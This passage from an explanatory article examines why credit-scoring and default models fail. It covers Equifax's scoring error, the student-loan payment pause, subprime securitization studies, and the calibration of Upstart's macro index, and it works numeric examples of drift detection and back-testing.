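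Checking a single input works better. Suppose 30% of applicants normally have an inquiry in the past month, and the error hides it for 12% of all applicants, so the recorded share falls to 18%. The PSI of that input is 0.08, eighty times that of the score. This is still below 0.1, but with 10,000 people in each sample, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.0002, so any test that accounts for sample size would raise an alarm. However, a lender that bought only the score had no inputs to check.

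A lender that also held the credit report could more simply subtract the opening date of the oldest account from the application date and compare the result with the attribute it had received. According to Equifax, the information in the reports had not changed, so they could be used for this comparison. Correct data should produce no mismatches, so the check needs neither a threshold nor a large sample. If 12% of files are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 1 − 0.88²⁵ = 96% chance of including at least one of them. A negative account age would be an even clearer sign of error, but it would appear only if the fixed date came before the account was opened. Neither check would catch a mistake in the report itself.

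Lenders that buy scores from more than one bureau could also have compared them. In a U.S. Senate (2022) letter to Equifax, three members of Congress cited a Wall Street Journal report that one big bank had received wrong scores for 18% of applicants, with an average swing of 8 points. If all of those scores were too low, the bank's average Equifax score fell by 0.18 × 8 = 1.4 points. If the gap between two bureaus' scores for the same person has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 1,700 applicants has a standard error of 30/√1,700 = 0.7 points, so a shift of 1.4 points is barely detectable. A big bank might see that many applicants in days, but a small one might not in three weeks. Errors in opposite directions would also partly cancel in the average.

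Waiting for defaults would hardly have helped lenders detect the error. The error affected only about three weeks of applications, lenders have no repayment record for applicants they wrongly refused, and a borrower who repays despite a wrongly low score does not look like a problem.

Equifax had the best opportunity to catch the error, because it could have run the old and new code on the same files before release and compared the scores. The CFPB found that it had put "test code" into the live system, and the Pennsylvania settlement requires it to review changes that could lower scores before deploying them. Comparing the old and new code would miss the error if testers did it on the same day as the date fixed in the code, because both versions would use the same date and produce the same scores. Testers would have to move the clock forward to see a difference.

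### Student loans in the payment pause

In the student-loan case, credit files changed because of policy, not a bug. Paused loans counted as current, so a borrower who was behind in 2019 could gain points in 2020 without paying anything. In 2025, missed payments returned to the files, and scores fell for people who might have stopped paying some time before.

Whether a score still meant the same risk depends on what else changed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants in 2019, 900 have no late student loan and default at a rate of 2%, and 100 have one and default at 20%, for a total of 18 + 20 = 38 defaults. The pause then turns every late loan into a current one, so the model treats all 1,000 files as clean and predicts 20 defaults. If the borrowers are otherwise the same, 38 still default, and a clean file now means a risk of 3.8% instead of 2%.

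But the pause also left borrowers with more money each month, which could help them pay their other debts. If that halved their defaults to 19, the model would look accurate by luck. Once the bills resumed, it would be wrong by a factor of nearly two until missed payments appeared in the files again. After 2025 the error could go the other way. Some people may have missed a payment because they lost track of a loan that had needed no attention for years. If the newly late borrowers default at 12%, a lender using a model that learned a 20% rate from the 2019 files will overcharge them.

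FICO found that the odds of repayment at a given score rose early in the pandemic and later fell back, which fits this account. But stimulus payments and relief on other debts ended in the same years, so the finding can't isolate the effect of student loans.

A lender that tracked late student loans as a separate input would have found this change much easier to spot than Equifax's. If the share of applicants with a late loan drops from 10% to 0.1%, the PSI of that input is 0.47. A lender that combined all late payments into one input would see a lower PSI. Checking for impossible values would not catch the change, because "current" is a valid entry. Comparing bureaus would not catch it either if all of them received the same status.

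The policy was public, so a lender could have tested its effect on the model before any new loans defaulted. It could have taken loans from 2019 with known outcomes, changed every late student loan to current, and rerun the model. In the example, the model then predicts 20 defaults, compared with 38 observed. This test would have missed the effect of the extra money borrowers had.

### Separating a data fault from a real shift

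That rehearsal is a simple form of counterfactual testing, which estimates how a model would have performed on old records if a particular change had already happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version for cases in which the population and the data pipeline may both have changed. In the paper, X is an applicant's true data and X* is what the lender records. A real shift changes P(X) or P(Y|X), while a data fault changes P(X*|X), the distribution of recorded values given the true ones.

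The recorded share of the 1,000 applicants with a late loan could fall from 10% to 5% because half as many applicants are behind. The lender should then expect 950 × 2% + 50 × 20% = 29 defaults. The share could also fall because a failed lookup in the loan database filled in "not late" for half of the applicants who were behind, and the lender should then still expect 38 defaults. PSI would be the same in both cases because the recorded data are the same.

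Two established methods for estimating performance without new outcomes each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting, which Wang used to explain falls in KS, reweights old records and gives 29 defaults here. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which gives 38. Leest and colleagues tried both on a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will fail to renew. They measured the error in each method's estimate of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who leave and the share of departing customers the model flags.

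| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed data lookup | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right and did worse than no method when its assumption was wrong. When both things changed, assuming no change worked best of the three options.

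Their alternative starts with evidence about the pipeline. For every record, the pipeline logs details such as whether each lookup succeeded, how old the data were and which software version processed them. If lookups begin to fail more often, the tester knows that there is a fault and how common it is. The tester then inflicts the same fault on old records with known outcomes, for instance by erasing half of the late-loan marks. Next, the tester reweights those records to match current applicants, using only inputs that the fault did not touch, such as income. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. A second run without the fault shows what a repair would be worth:

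repair gain = performance (current population, fault repaired) − performance (current population, fault present).

A log that records the opening date and the application date next to the calculated age would help detect an error like Equifax's. If the same two dates give a different age from one week to the next, the cause is a change in the code rather than in the applicants.

The team tested the method on 15 data sets by adding simulated faults to real records. One set was LendingClub loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, with models trained on the earlier months and tested on later ones. The faults made inputs unavailable in some runs and changed an input's categories, scale or limits in others. The table gives the average error, in hundredths, in the estimated performance of the default models.

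| Method | AUC, missing inputs | AUC, altered inputs | F1, missing inputs | F1, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 2.80 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Importance weighting | 2.12 | 2.06 | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| Optimal transport | 2.76 | 3.33 | 4.22 | 4.64 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 1.95 | 1.79 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Reproduce fault and population change | 1.15 | 1.10 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

The full method cut the error for AUC by about 60% compared with assuming no change. It did not help for F1, and with missing inputs the lender would have done better to keep its old estimate. This may be because F1 depends on how many borrowers default, which can change for reasons the recorded inputs do not capture. On most of the other data sets, the full method gave the lowest errors for both kinds of fault.

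The method also estimated well how much a repair would improve AUC. For altered inputs in the loan data, assuming that a repair would achieve nothing gave an average error of 0.0129 in AUC. Reproducing the fault reduced the error to 0.0039, and adding the population change reduced it to 0.0031. Most of the benefit came from reproducing the fault, the simpler step, which is encouraging for a lender that can't model its population well.

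The researchers also followed the streaming model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6 the biggest fault was a lookup that failed for many customers, but fixing it would have improved the model very little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped the most. In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply, and the method missed it because the share of customers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, which the reweighted old records could not reproduce.

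In the main experiments, the method was also given a list of the faults present. When four faults occurred together, its errors grew as fewer of them were identified, and the experiments did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault. A lender has a more basic problem with a bureau score, because the logs that would reveal a fault belong to the bureau. The lender could ask the bureau to send the calculation date and software version with every score, which would at least let it compare scores from before and after a software release.

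## Subprime mortgage models, 1997–2006

In the US market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, new borrowers became riskier than earlier borrowers with the same recorded data. This differs from Equifax's error and the student-loan pause, which changed people's records without changing the people. Subprime lenders had begun to sell most of their loans, which gave them less reason to find out whether borrowers would repay.

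### Why lenders stopped asking

Securitization means pooling loans and selling them to investors as bonds. According to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), the share of new subprime mortgages that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see hard information, such as the borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. They couldn't see soft information, which an outsider cannot verify, such as how secure the borrower's job was or whether the appraiser had inflated the home's value.

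Suppose 1,000 people apply with the same score and LTV; 800 have a 5% chance of default and 200 have a 40% chance. A lender that plans to keep the loans pays an officer to interview everyone, and the officer identifies and rejects 150 of the riskier group. Of the 850 loans made, 40 + 20 = 60 default, or 7.1%, and a model trained on these loans predicts that rate for this score and LTV. Then the lender starts selling every loan at a price that depends only on score and LTV. Interviews now only cost money and lose sales, so the lender drops them and approves everyone. Defaults rise to 40 + 80 = 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, which is concept drift caused by the lender's own incentives.

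Rajan and colleagues formalize the same logic in a model where a lender sells a random share of its loans. Once that share is high enough, the lender stops paying for soft information about applicants whose hard information is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and relies on hard information alone. Investors in the model anticipate this and pay less for the loans. The losses fall on anyone who keeps using a default model from the earlier period.

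Before any loans defaulted, interest rates showed that lenders were relying less on soft information. When lenders use soft information, two borrowers with the same score and LTV can get quite different rates. Score and LTV explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed about three times as fast for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, as for higher scores. This narrowing is evidence against the explanation that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, which should have widened the spread.

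### A model fitted to older loans

The team used data on 2.9 million securitized subprime home-purchase loans. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate the odds of default, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. The inputs were credit score, LTV, interest rate, loan type and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment. Low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not document their income, had their own weights.

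They then used the model, unchanged, to predict defaults within 24 months on loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitized about 70% of them. The last two columns of the table come from separate models that the team refitted each year to all earlier loans.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Shortfall (points) | Low documentation, refitted (points) | Full documentation, refitted (points) |
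|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

Loans from 2006 defaulted more than four times as often as predicted. The data end in May 2008, when many of those loans were less than 24 months old, so the final gap between actual and predicted default rates was probably larger. The gap was widest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios (LTVs). For 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the gap, and an LTV 10 points higher added about 2.

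As a control, the team predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier loans. The shortfall was below 1 point in both years, too small to distinguish from zero. However, in 2001 and 2002 the refitted models did no worse on low-documentation loans than on full-documentation ones. This fits the theory less well, and something else must have contributed to the early errors.

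One possible cause is that the model uses the interest rate as an input. A rate 2 points lower cuts the predicted odds of default by 37%. Mortgage rates fell across the US market in the early 2000s, so the model would have rated borrowers as safer just because market rates had fallen. This may help explain why predicted defaults halved between 2001 and 2004, since a rise in average scores from 611 to 639 accounts for only about a third of the drop. Refitting the model every year should reduce the problem, and the refitted models do have smaller shortfalls.

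### How much falling house prices explain

The fall in house prices doesn't seem to fully explain the missed defaults. Falling prices can lead to defaults because a borrower who can't keep up with payments can clear the debt by selling only if the house is worth more than the loan. But a national price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans made in 2004 or before had passed their 24 months by then, and the original model still missed more than half of the defaults on 2004 loans. Local price falls also can't easily explain the gap between low- and full-documentation loans, since lenders made both kinds in largely the same places.

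Rajan and colleagues also gave the refitted model the change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. This made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, but it reduced the shortfall from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. They conclude that about half of the error remains.

That probably gives their theory too much credit. The model had learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when prices rose, so it may have underestimated defaults when prices fall. State averages also hide sharper local falls. The difference between low- and full-documentation loans before the crash is stronger evidence for the theory, but it was only 1.0 points for 2003 loans and 1.7 for 2004 loans.

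In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) object that default models also fail without private securitization, which largely disappeared around 2008. They fitted models to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and tested them on mortgages from all the other years. A model fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults on 2015 home-purchase loans, even though they gave it the actual later house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment rates. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, typically did worse than logistic regression.

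Their explanation is that inputs such as LTV are only proxies for the events that cause default. A small deposit is risky if house prices fall, because the borrower soon owes more than the house is worth, but it matters much less if they rise. Among 2007 home-purchase loans, borrowers with an LTV above 99% were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than similar borrowers with an LTV below 60%. Among 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points. This shows that a model can fail even if lenders' incentives don't change, but incentives may still have played a part before 2007. A changing economy alone doesn't explain why, from 2003, the errors were larger for borrowers who hadn't documented their income.

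### The jump at a score of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, tested the effect of selling loans more directly. They argued that investors used a rule of thumb that made them more willing to buy loans to borrowers with a FICO score of at least 620. Among low-documentation loans, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, even though their scores implied almost the same risk, or slightly less. They estimated that a doubling of securitization volume was associated with about 20% more defaults, and concluded that easier sales had made lenders less careful.

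Bubb and Kaufman (2011) explain the jump differently. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac published research showing that about half of defaults involved borrowers with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. The two companies then added score cut-offs to their guidelines on how closely lenders should check each application. Even a lender that keeps all its loans might use such a rule. A closer check costs about the same for everyone but prevents more defaults among people with low scores, so it is worth doing only below some cut-off. Defaults would then jump just above the cut-off even if nobody sold a loan. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample, which consisted of loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not.

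Keys and colleagues replied that this sample wrongly mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig then compared securitized and bank-held loans across the prime and subprime markets, and again found that securitization affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman, who published their paper in a journal in 2014, still held that the jumps were not evidence that securitization had led to lax screening.

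The dispute is unresolved, but it has narrowed to low-documentation loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman's objection doesn't affect the evidence of Rajan and colleagues, because that evidence doesn't depend on a cut-off.

### Which tests could have caught it

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted under one economic policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) apply this "Lucas critique" to default models in the published version of their study. Once investors pay for loans according to a few recorded inputs, lenders have a reason to ignore everything else. Loans made before that change contain no examples of how lenders behave after it. (Kiefer and Mayock note that economists have found relatively little empirical support for the critique in general,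 though some blame weak tests.)

Adding more years of old data doesn't solve this problem, and Rajan and colleagues warn that it can make things worse by mixing periods with different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock, however, found that fitting logistic models to a mix of good and bad years generally made them more stable. These findings can both be right, because recessions recur and old data includes examples of them, but it has no examples of how loans perform under a new incentive.

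An ordinary out-of-time test would have missed the problem. The model passed one such test, the control test on loans from 1999 and 2000. PSI would have been misleading. Average scores rose from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006, about half a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed with an unchanged spread, PSI is roughly (33/70)² = 0.22, which is high enough to warrant an investigation, but that investigation would have found that borrowers' scores had improved.

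Comparing predicted with observed defaults would have shown, though slowly, that the predictions were too low. The outcomes of all the 2001 loans were known by the end of 2003, and 16% had defaulted instead of the predicted 12%. After that date, lenders made more than two-thirds of the loans in the study.

The result of comparing sold and retained loans depends on how lenders choose which loans to sell. If the lender in the earlier example sells 90% of its loans at random, it has little reason to interview anyone. The loans it keeps then default at 12%, just like the ones it sells, so the comparison doesn't reveal the weaker screening. If it keeps the loans it believes are safest, the comparison shows a gap even if the lender checks everyone as carefully as before. Elul calculated in 2015 that privately securitized loans were 20% more likely to become delinquent after controlling for observable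 risk factors, but either weaker screening or the choice of which loans to sell could produce such a gap. A more informative test would compare lenders that sell most of their loans with lenders that keep most of theirs, for borrowers with the same recorded data in the same year.

Investors could have had an earlier warning by checking each year how much of the variation in interest rates the recorded inputs explained, since they knew a loan's rate as soon as they bought it. A rise from 14% in 2000 to 32% in 2003 would have suggested that lenders were using less information of their own, though better credit scores or more standardised contracts could also have raised the figure.

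A lender could also have stress-tested its model before it started selling loans, by assuming that its officers would stop refusing people on soft information. In the example, adding back the 150 refused applicants raises the default rate from 7.1% to 12%, though the lender would have to guess how often those applicants default. *Anticipating market model failure* (Whitmore, 2014) suggests that risk managers could foresee such failures by watching for competitive pressure, which pushed lenders towards no-documentation loans and weaker quality control. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% only in November 2007.

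## Upstart's lending model, 2020–2026

Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults years after subprime borrowers began to default more often than expected. A lender can avoid this delay by adjusting its model to the economy every month, but it may then adjust to changes that aren't real. Upstart, a US company founded in 2012, has had both problems. Some of its loans from before 2022 did worse than forecast when pandemic relief ended. In 2025 it lost revenue because its model tightened lending in response to signals that soon reversed.

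Upstart runs a loan marketplace, mostly for personal loans. Its model estimates each applicant's risk from thousands of inputs, including education, and one of more than 100 banks and credit unions makes the loan. Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees. Banks keep some of the loans and sell many of the riskier ones to institutional investors, so Upstart does not bear most of the losses when its model gets a borrower's probability of default (PD) wrong.

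### Pandemic relief and its end

In 2020, while government stimulus helped people pay their bills, defaults on Upstart's loans were far below forecast. From late 2021, as the stimulus ran out, defaults exceeded forecast. In an update on its credit performance, Upstart gave expected returns by vintage (all the loans made in one quarter). Among the 2018 to 2021 vintages bought by institutional investors, it expected 12 to beat their targets and five to fall short, a total of 17 even though four years have only 16 quarters. It expected every vintage kept by banks to meet or exceed its target.

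The difference makes sense if the investors' loans were riskier. A 50% rise in defaults adds one percentage point to a PD of 2% but eight points to a PD of 16%. However, these figures are Upstart's own forecasts of returns, so they are weaker evidence than a table of predicted and observed defaults.

The model may still have ranked borrowers well. In a marketing report on the pandemic, Upstart claims that its risk tiers were six times more effective than credit score bands at separating borrowers by their risk of payment trouble. The report also says that the industry's average rate of "impairment", which presumably includes borrowers in hardship programmes, rose by 10 percentage points to nearly 16% in May 2020. A lender that took this rise as a forecast of defaults would have tightened its lending sharply just before its borrowers became safer.

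Recalibrating to recent loans can also increase a model's error at the next turning point. For example, 1,000 borrowers might produce 100 defaults in a normal year, 60 with pandemic relief, and 130 once relief has ended and prices have risen. A model fitted to pre-pandemic loans predicts 100 throughout, which is 40 too many during relief and 30 too few afterward. A model recalibrated to the relief period correctly predicts 60 during relief but still predicts 60 when relief ends, which is 70 too few.

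### How the Upstart Macro Index works

Upstart publishes an estimate of how much the economy is adding to defaults, called the Upstart Macro Index (UMI). It can be written as

UMI = default rate of a pool of borrowers in the current economy / default rate of the same pool in a normal economy.

A UMI of 1.0 means defaults are at their long-run average, and 1.46 means they are 46% higher. At 1.46, a pool that would normally have a 10% default rate would have a 14.6% rate.

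Upstart (2026) describes the calculation in general terms. Its model predicts, for each month of a loan's life, whether the borrower will be on time, late or in default, and how likely the borrower is to move from one state to another. Defaults come three to five months after the first missed payment, so these moves give earlier evidence. The model also takes calendar time as an input. Upstart isolates the effect of the economy by comparing the model's predictions for different calendar dates, while the other inputs account for changes in borrowers and loans.

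Suppose that in a normal month 2% of borrowers in a pool miss a payment and half of those eventually default, for a default rate of 1%. This month 2.8% miss a payment. The first estimate of UMI assumes that half of them will default as usual, which gives a default rate of 1.4% and a UMI of 1.4. If only 45% of them eventually default, the rate is 1.26% and the first estimate was too high.

UMI is meant to measure concept drift without the effect of population shift, because the other inputs account for who borrowed. But the calendar input also captures anything those inputs miss. If a competitor attracts the most reliable borrowers among people with identical records, Upstart's defaults and UMI both rise, although the economy hasn't changed. Wang's procedure for explaining a fall in KS has a similar weakness, but it attributes the unexplained part to "the model" rather than to the economy.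 Upstart notes that UMI is highly correlated with the savings rate, inflation and interest rates, but many other things could have moved together with those series over a few years.

The definition of "normal" is also a judgement. According to Upstart (2026), UMI has been above 1.0 since February 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in January 2024. After more than four years of readings above 1.0, that level may no longer describe a normal economy. This matters less for pricing, because a lender could halve the baseline and double the index without changing any PD.

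Upstart prices new loans with its latest UMI estimate, so a high UMI doesn't mean that loans are losing money either. Whether they do depends on how UMI changes after they are priced. A loan priced for a UMI of 1.0 would have been 68% more likely than planned to default in a month when UMI was 1.68. A loan priced for 1.68 would be about 11% less likely than planned to default when UMI is 1.5.

### Revisions to the index

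Until July 2026, Upstart updated the index, including its values for past months, every week as more payments came in. In the release that added April 2026, Upstart listed the changes since its previous monthly release on 30 April.

| Month of payments | UMI on 30 April | UMI in the next monthly release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| February 2026 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| March 2026 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
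| April 2026 | – | 1.46 |

On 30 April, Upstart estimated that the economy's effect on defaults had risen by 0.06 between February and March. Its next release revised the rise to 0.02. A model that had tightened lending because of the first figure would have been responding mostly to an error. April's rise of 0.09 was also a first estimate, and a revision as large as March's would have cut it to 0.04.

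Changes in method also alter UMI's history. In February 2026 Upstart began counting partial charge-offs (debts written off in part) from when the borrower first fell behind, and it recalculated all vintages to match. It then said UMI had generally declined over the past nine months, a period that includes the summer of 2025, when a rise in UMI led the model to cut approvals. The two accounts are compatible if that rise was temporary.

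Since 8 July 2026, Upstart has labeled each reading by its publication date and left it unchanged unless it finds an error or makes a major upgrade to the index. The series now usefully records roughly what Upstart believed when it priced its loans, but outsiders can no longer see how far the first estimates were off. Upstart could publish both series, or give a range for each reading instead of a single number.

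### The tightening of 2025

In early May 2025 Upstart released a new version of its model, Model 22. Upstart's conversion rate, the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second. In August the company raised its forecast of 2025 fee revenue from $920 million to $990 million.

In the third quarter the conversion rate fell to 20.6%. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), fee revenue was $259 million, which Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, put at roughly 6% below internal expectations. That is a shortfall of about $16 million. Datta said UMI rose by almost 0.2 during the quarter before subsiding. With UMI at around 1.4, a rise of 0.2 means about 14% more expected defaults. The model approved fewer people and offered smaller loans at higher rates.

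Part of the tightening came instead from borrowers repaying early more often. Early repayment usually indicates healthier finances, but it also leaves less interest to cover the loans that default, so the model raised rates in the short term.

Dave Girouard, then chief executive, said in his prepared remarks, "The system is behaving exactly as it was designed." Answering an analyst on the same call, he said that the model was "maybe overreacting", and added that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. Both statements can be true, because a system designed to respond quickly to new data will sometimes respond to noise. Working as designed therefore doesn't justify the model's behaviour, since the design may need to change.

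Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, attributed the model's behaviour partly to real economic volatility, partly to the model's own design and partly to sampling variance, the chance differences between Upstart's borrowers and the wider population. His team had changed the calibration method since the start of the quarter, and he expected this to cut unwanted month-to-month volatility in conversion by about half.

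Sampling variance probably can't explain the whole rise. Upstart said that about 105,000 payments fell due each day, or about 3.15 million a month. If 1% of them lead to serious arrears, that is 31,500 cases, with a random error of about √31,500 = 177, or 0.6%. With UMI at 1.4, this is less than 0.01, far smaller than the rise of almost 0.2. But for a group of borrowers that accounts for 1% of payments, the random error is about ten times as large, or 0.08. Gu mentioned elevated risk signals in "various pockets of borrowers", and noise is a much more plausible explanation for movements at that level.

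Upstart estimates the index for separate groups. Datta put it at around 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and "quite a bit higher" for those with credit scores in the low to mid-700s. Upstart compares each group's defaults with that group's own record before the pandemic, so the borrowers with higher scores can have a higher index and still default less often.

A change in applicants could also have lowered the conversion rate. Based on the reported figures, rate requests rose from about 1.56 million in the second quarter to 2.08 million in the third. If the first 1.56 million had converted at the second-quarter rate of 23.9% and the additional 520,000 at 11%, the overall rate would have fallen to 20.6% without any tightening by the model. Gu acknowledged that Upstart had reached people who were a little less likely to qualify, although he and Girouard said the main cause was a more conservative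 model. Upstart also began counting home loan requests in the calculation that quarter, but estimated that this would have lowered earlier rates by less than half a percentage point (Upstart, 2025).

Upstart could separate these causes by rerunning the third quarter's applications with the second quarter's calibration. The part of the fall in approvals that remained would be due to the applicants, and the rest of the fall to the recalibration. The test would be less reliable for explaining changes in the share of people who accept their offers, since nobody knows how they would have responded to a different interest rate.

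Analysts on the call noted that other lenders were reporting good volumes and improving credit. Gu replied that those lenders rely on older evidence, such as charge-offs, which may come 180 days after a borrower first falls behind. His point about timing is fair, but it means that comparing Upstart with other lenders could not have settled the matter that summer.

It is still unclear how much of the tightening was a mistake. Gu said that with hindsight one could call it "a bit of a false negative", while Girouard was reluctant to do so. The later fall in UMI doesn't settle this, because risk may really have risen for two months. Defaults on loans made that quarter will give better evidence, but only about people who got a loan.

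### When to react and when to wait

A worked example shows what halving the noise could achieve. A lender makes $10 million of loans a month to one group of borrowers. In a normal economy 10% of them default, and the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default. Its index for the group has been 1.3, but the latest reading is 1.5.

If the rise is real and the lender ignores it for a month, its losses will exceed its estimate by

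0.2 × 10% × 60% × $10 million = $120,000.

If the rise is noise and the lender tightens, suppose it loses 15% of its business for the month. At an expected profit of 4%, that costs it 15% × 4% × $10 million = $60,000. (This leaves out the extra interest from people who accept the higher rates.) The lender should tighten if p, the chance that the rise is real, satisfies

p × $120,000 > (1 − p) × $60,000,

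which means p > 1/3.

Now suppose that in one month out of 20 the true index jumps from 1.3 to 1.5 and stays there, and otherwise doesn't change. The errors in the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a reading of 1.5 is about four times as likely after a real jump as without one. The odds of a real jump were 1 to 19 before the reading, so they are now about 4 to 19, a chance of 17%.

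| Standard deviation of the error | Chance the rise is real after one reading of 1.5 | After two such readings | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 17% | 46% | Wait a month, then tighten |
| 0.06 | 93% | Over 99% | Tighten at once |

With the noisier index, the lender is better off waiting for a second reading before tightening, though it may then act a month late. If it tightened whenever a reading reached 1.5, about 5% of groups would set off a false alarm every month. With half the noise, fewer than one group in 1,000 would, so the lender can act on the first reading.

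Reducing noise can help a lender respond faster as well as more steadily, but that depends on the method. Halving the error by collecting more data would require four times as many payments. Averaging the last four monthly readings also halves it, but after a real jump of 0.2 the average moves by only 0.05 in the first month. Pooling similar groups avoids that delay but can hide a problem that affects just one of them. Gu did not say which technique Upstart had used, so it is hard to judge whether the steadier model would also respond more slowly to the next real downturn.

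Girouard's preference for overreacting makes sense in this example, where a missed change costs twice as much as a false alarm. But overreacting mainly reduced Upstart's fees, while underreacting would mainly have hurt the banks and investors that owned the loans (Upstart itself held about $1.2 billion of loans). Upstart therefore had an incentive to keep lending, much as the subprime lenders did. However, it depends on repeat investors who can see how its loans perform, and in 2025, at least, it accepted the loss of fees.

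### Lawsuits over both episodes

Shareholders have sued Upstart over both episodes, making nearly opposite complaints about the model. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a suit filed in May 2022 alleged that the model could not adequately account for macroeconomic factors such as interest rates, and that Upstart hid the resulting harm to its business. The plaintiff dropped that suit in July 2022, but a related one continued in federal court in Ohio.

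On 29 September 2023 the Ohio court let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023) reports that investors could pursue claims that Upstart had made misleading statements about its underwriting model, but that some of the challenged statements were not grounds for a suit. The judge also dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor in Upstart. Third Point's law firm, Willkie (2023), said the plaintiffs were seeking more than $2.2 billion.

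The court certified the case as a class action in March 2025, and in September 2025 it allowed an amended complaint that made Third Point a defendant again. Third Point again asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, and the plaintiffs opposed the request in January 2026. Upstart reported no decision on the request in its February 2026 annual report. It said the remaining claims were without merit and that it could not estimate a possible loss.

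Anthony Dunn, a shareholder, filed the second case in federal court in California on 7 April 2026. In his *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), Dunn alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to negative economic signals, and that Upstart overstated the model's accuracy and issued unreliable revenue forecasts. Upstart's share price fell 9.7% the day after it announced its results in November 2025. The case is assigned to Judge James Donato, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors. A commentator on securities law wrote in The D&O Diary (2026) that he would have expected such a company to get into trouble for lending too freely rather than too cautiously.

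The courts have to decide whether Upstart misled its investors, not whether its model was good. But Dunn's complaint does raise a question about testing, because Upstart would have had to know how often the model overreacted. Gu's remarks suggest that his team was still working out how noisy the calibration was during the quarter when the model tightened.

### Loan performance in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Upstart arranged 574,089 loans, up 34% from a year earlier, and its fee revenue rose 41% to a record $364 million. But Gu, who became chief executive in May, said the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook. IT-Times reported that the company had lowered its forecast for the year.

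UMI indirectly indicates how the loans are doing. It rose from 1.46 on 3 June to 1.49 on 8 July, and Upstart put it at 1.53 on 3 November. If Upstart priced its June loans for a UMI of 1.46, borrowers are now about 5% more likely to default in a given month than it assumed. Upstart says it adjusts its models conservatively, so it may have allowed for some of this. Loans made in October totalled $1.25 billion, down from a monthly average of about $1.37 billion in the third quarter. The drop is consistent with the model tightening again, but lending also tends to be slower in the fourth quarter.

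Prompt tightening will protect investors if this rise in UMI is real, but Upstart will have lost fees again if the rise reverses. Upstart can't tell which is the case from a reading of 1.53 alone, but the payments due over the following months will help.

### Testing against past turning points

In a back-test, a lender reruns its model on past data and compares the results with what happened. To test how the model adjusts to the economy, the lender would recalibrate it month by month through earlier booms and slumps, using only the data available at each date. A lender could easily break this last condition by using UMI's revised history. In that history, UMI rose by 0.02 in March 2026, but on 30 April Upstart estimated the rise at 0.06. The test would therefore make the model look about three times steadier than it would have been.

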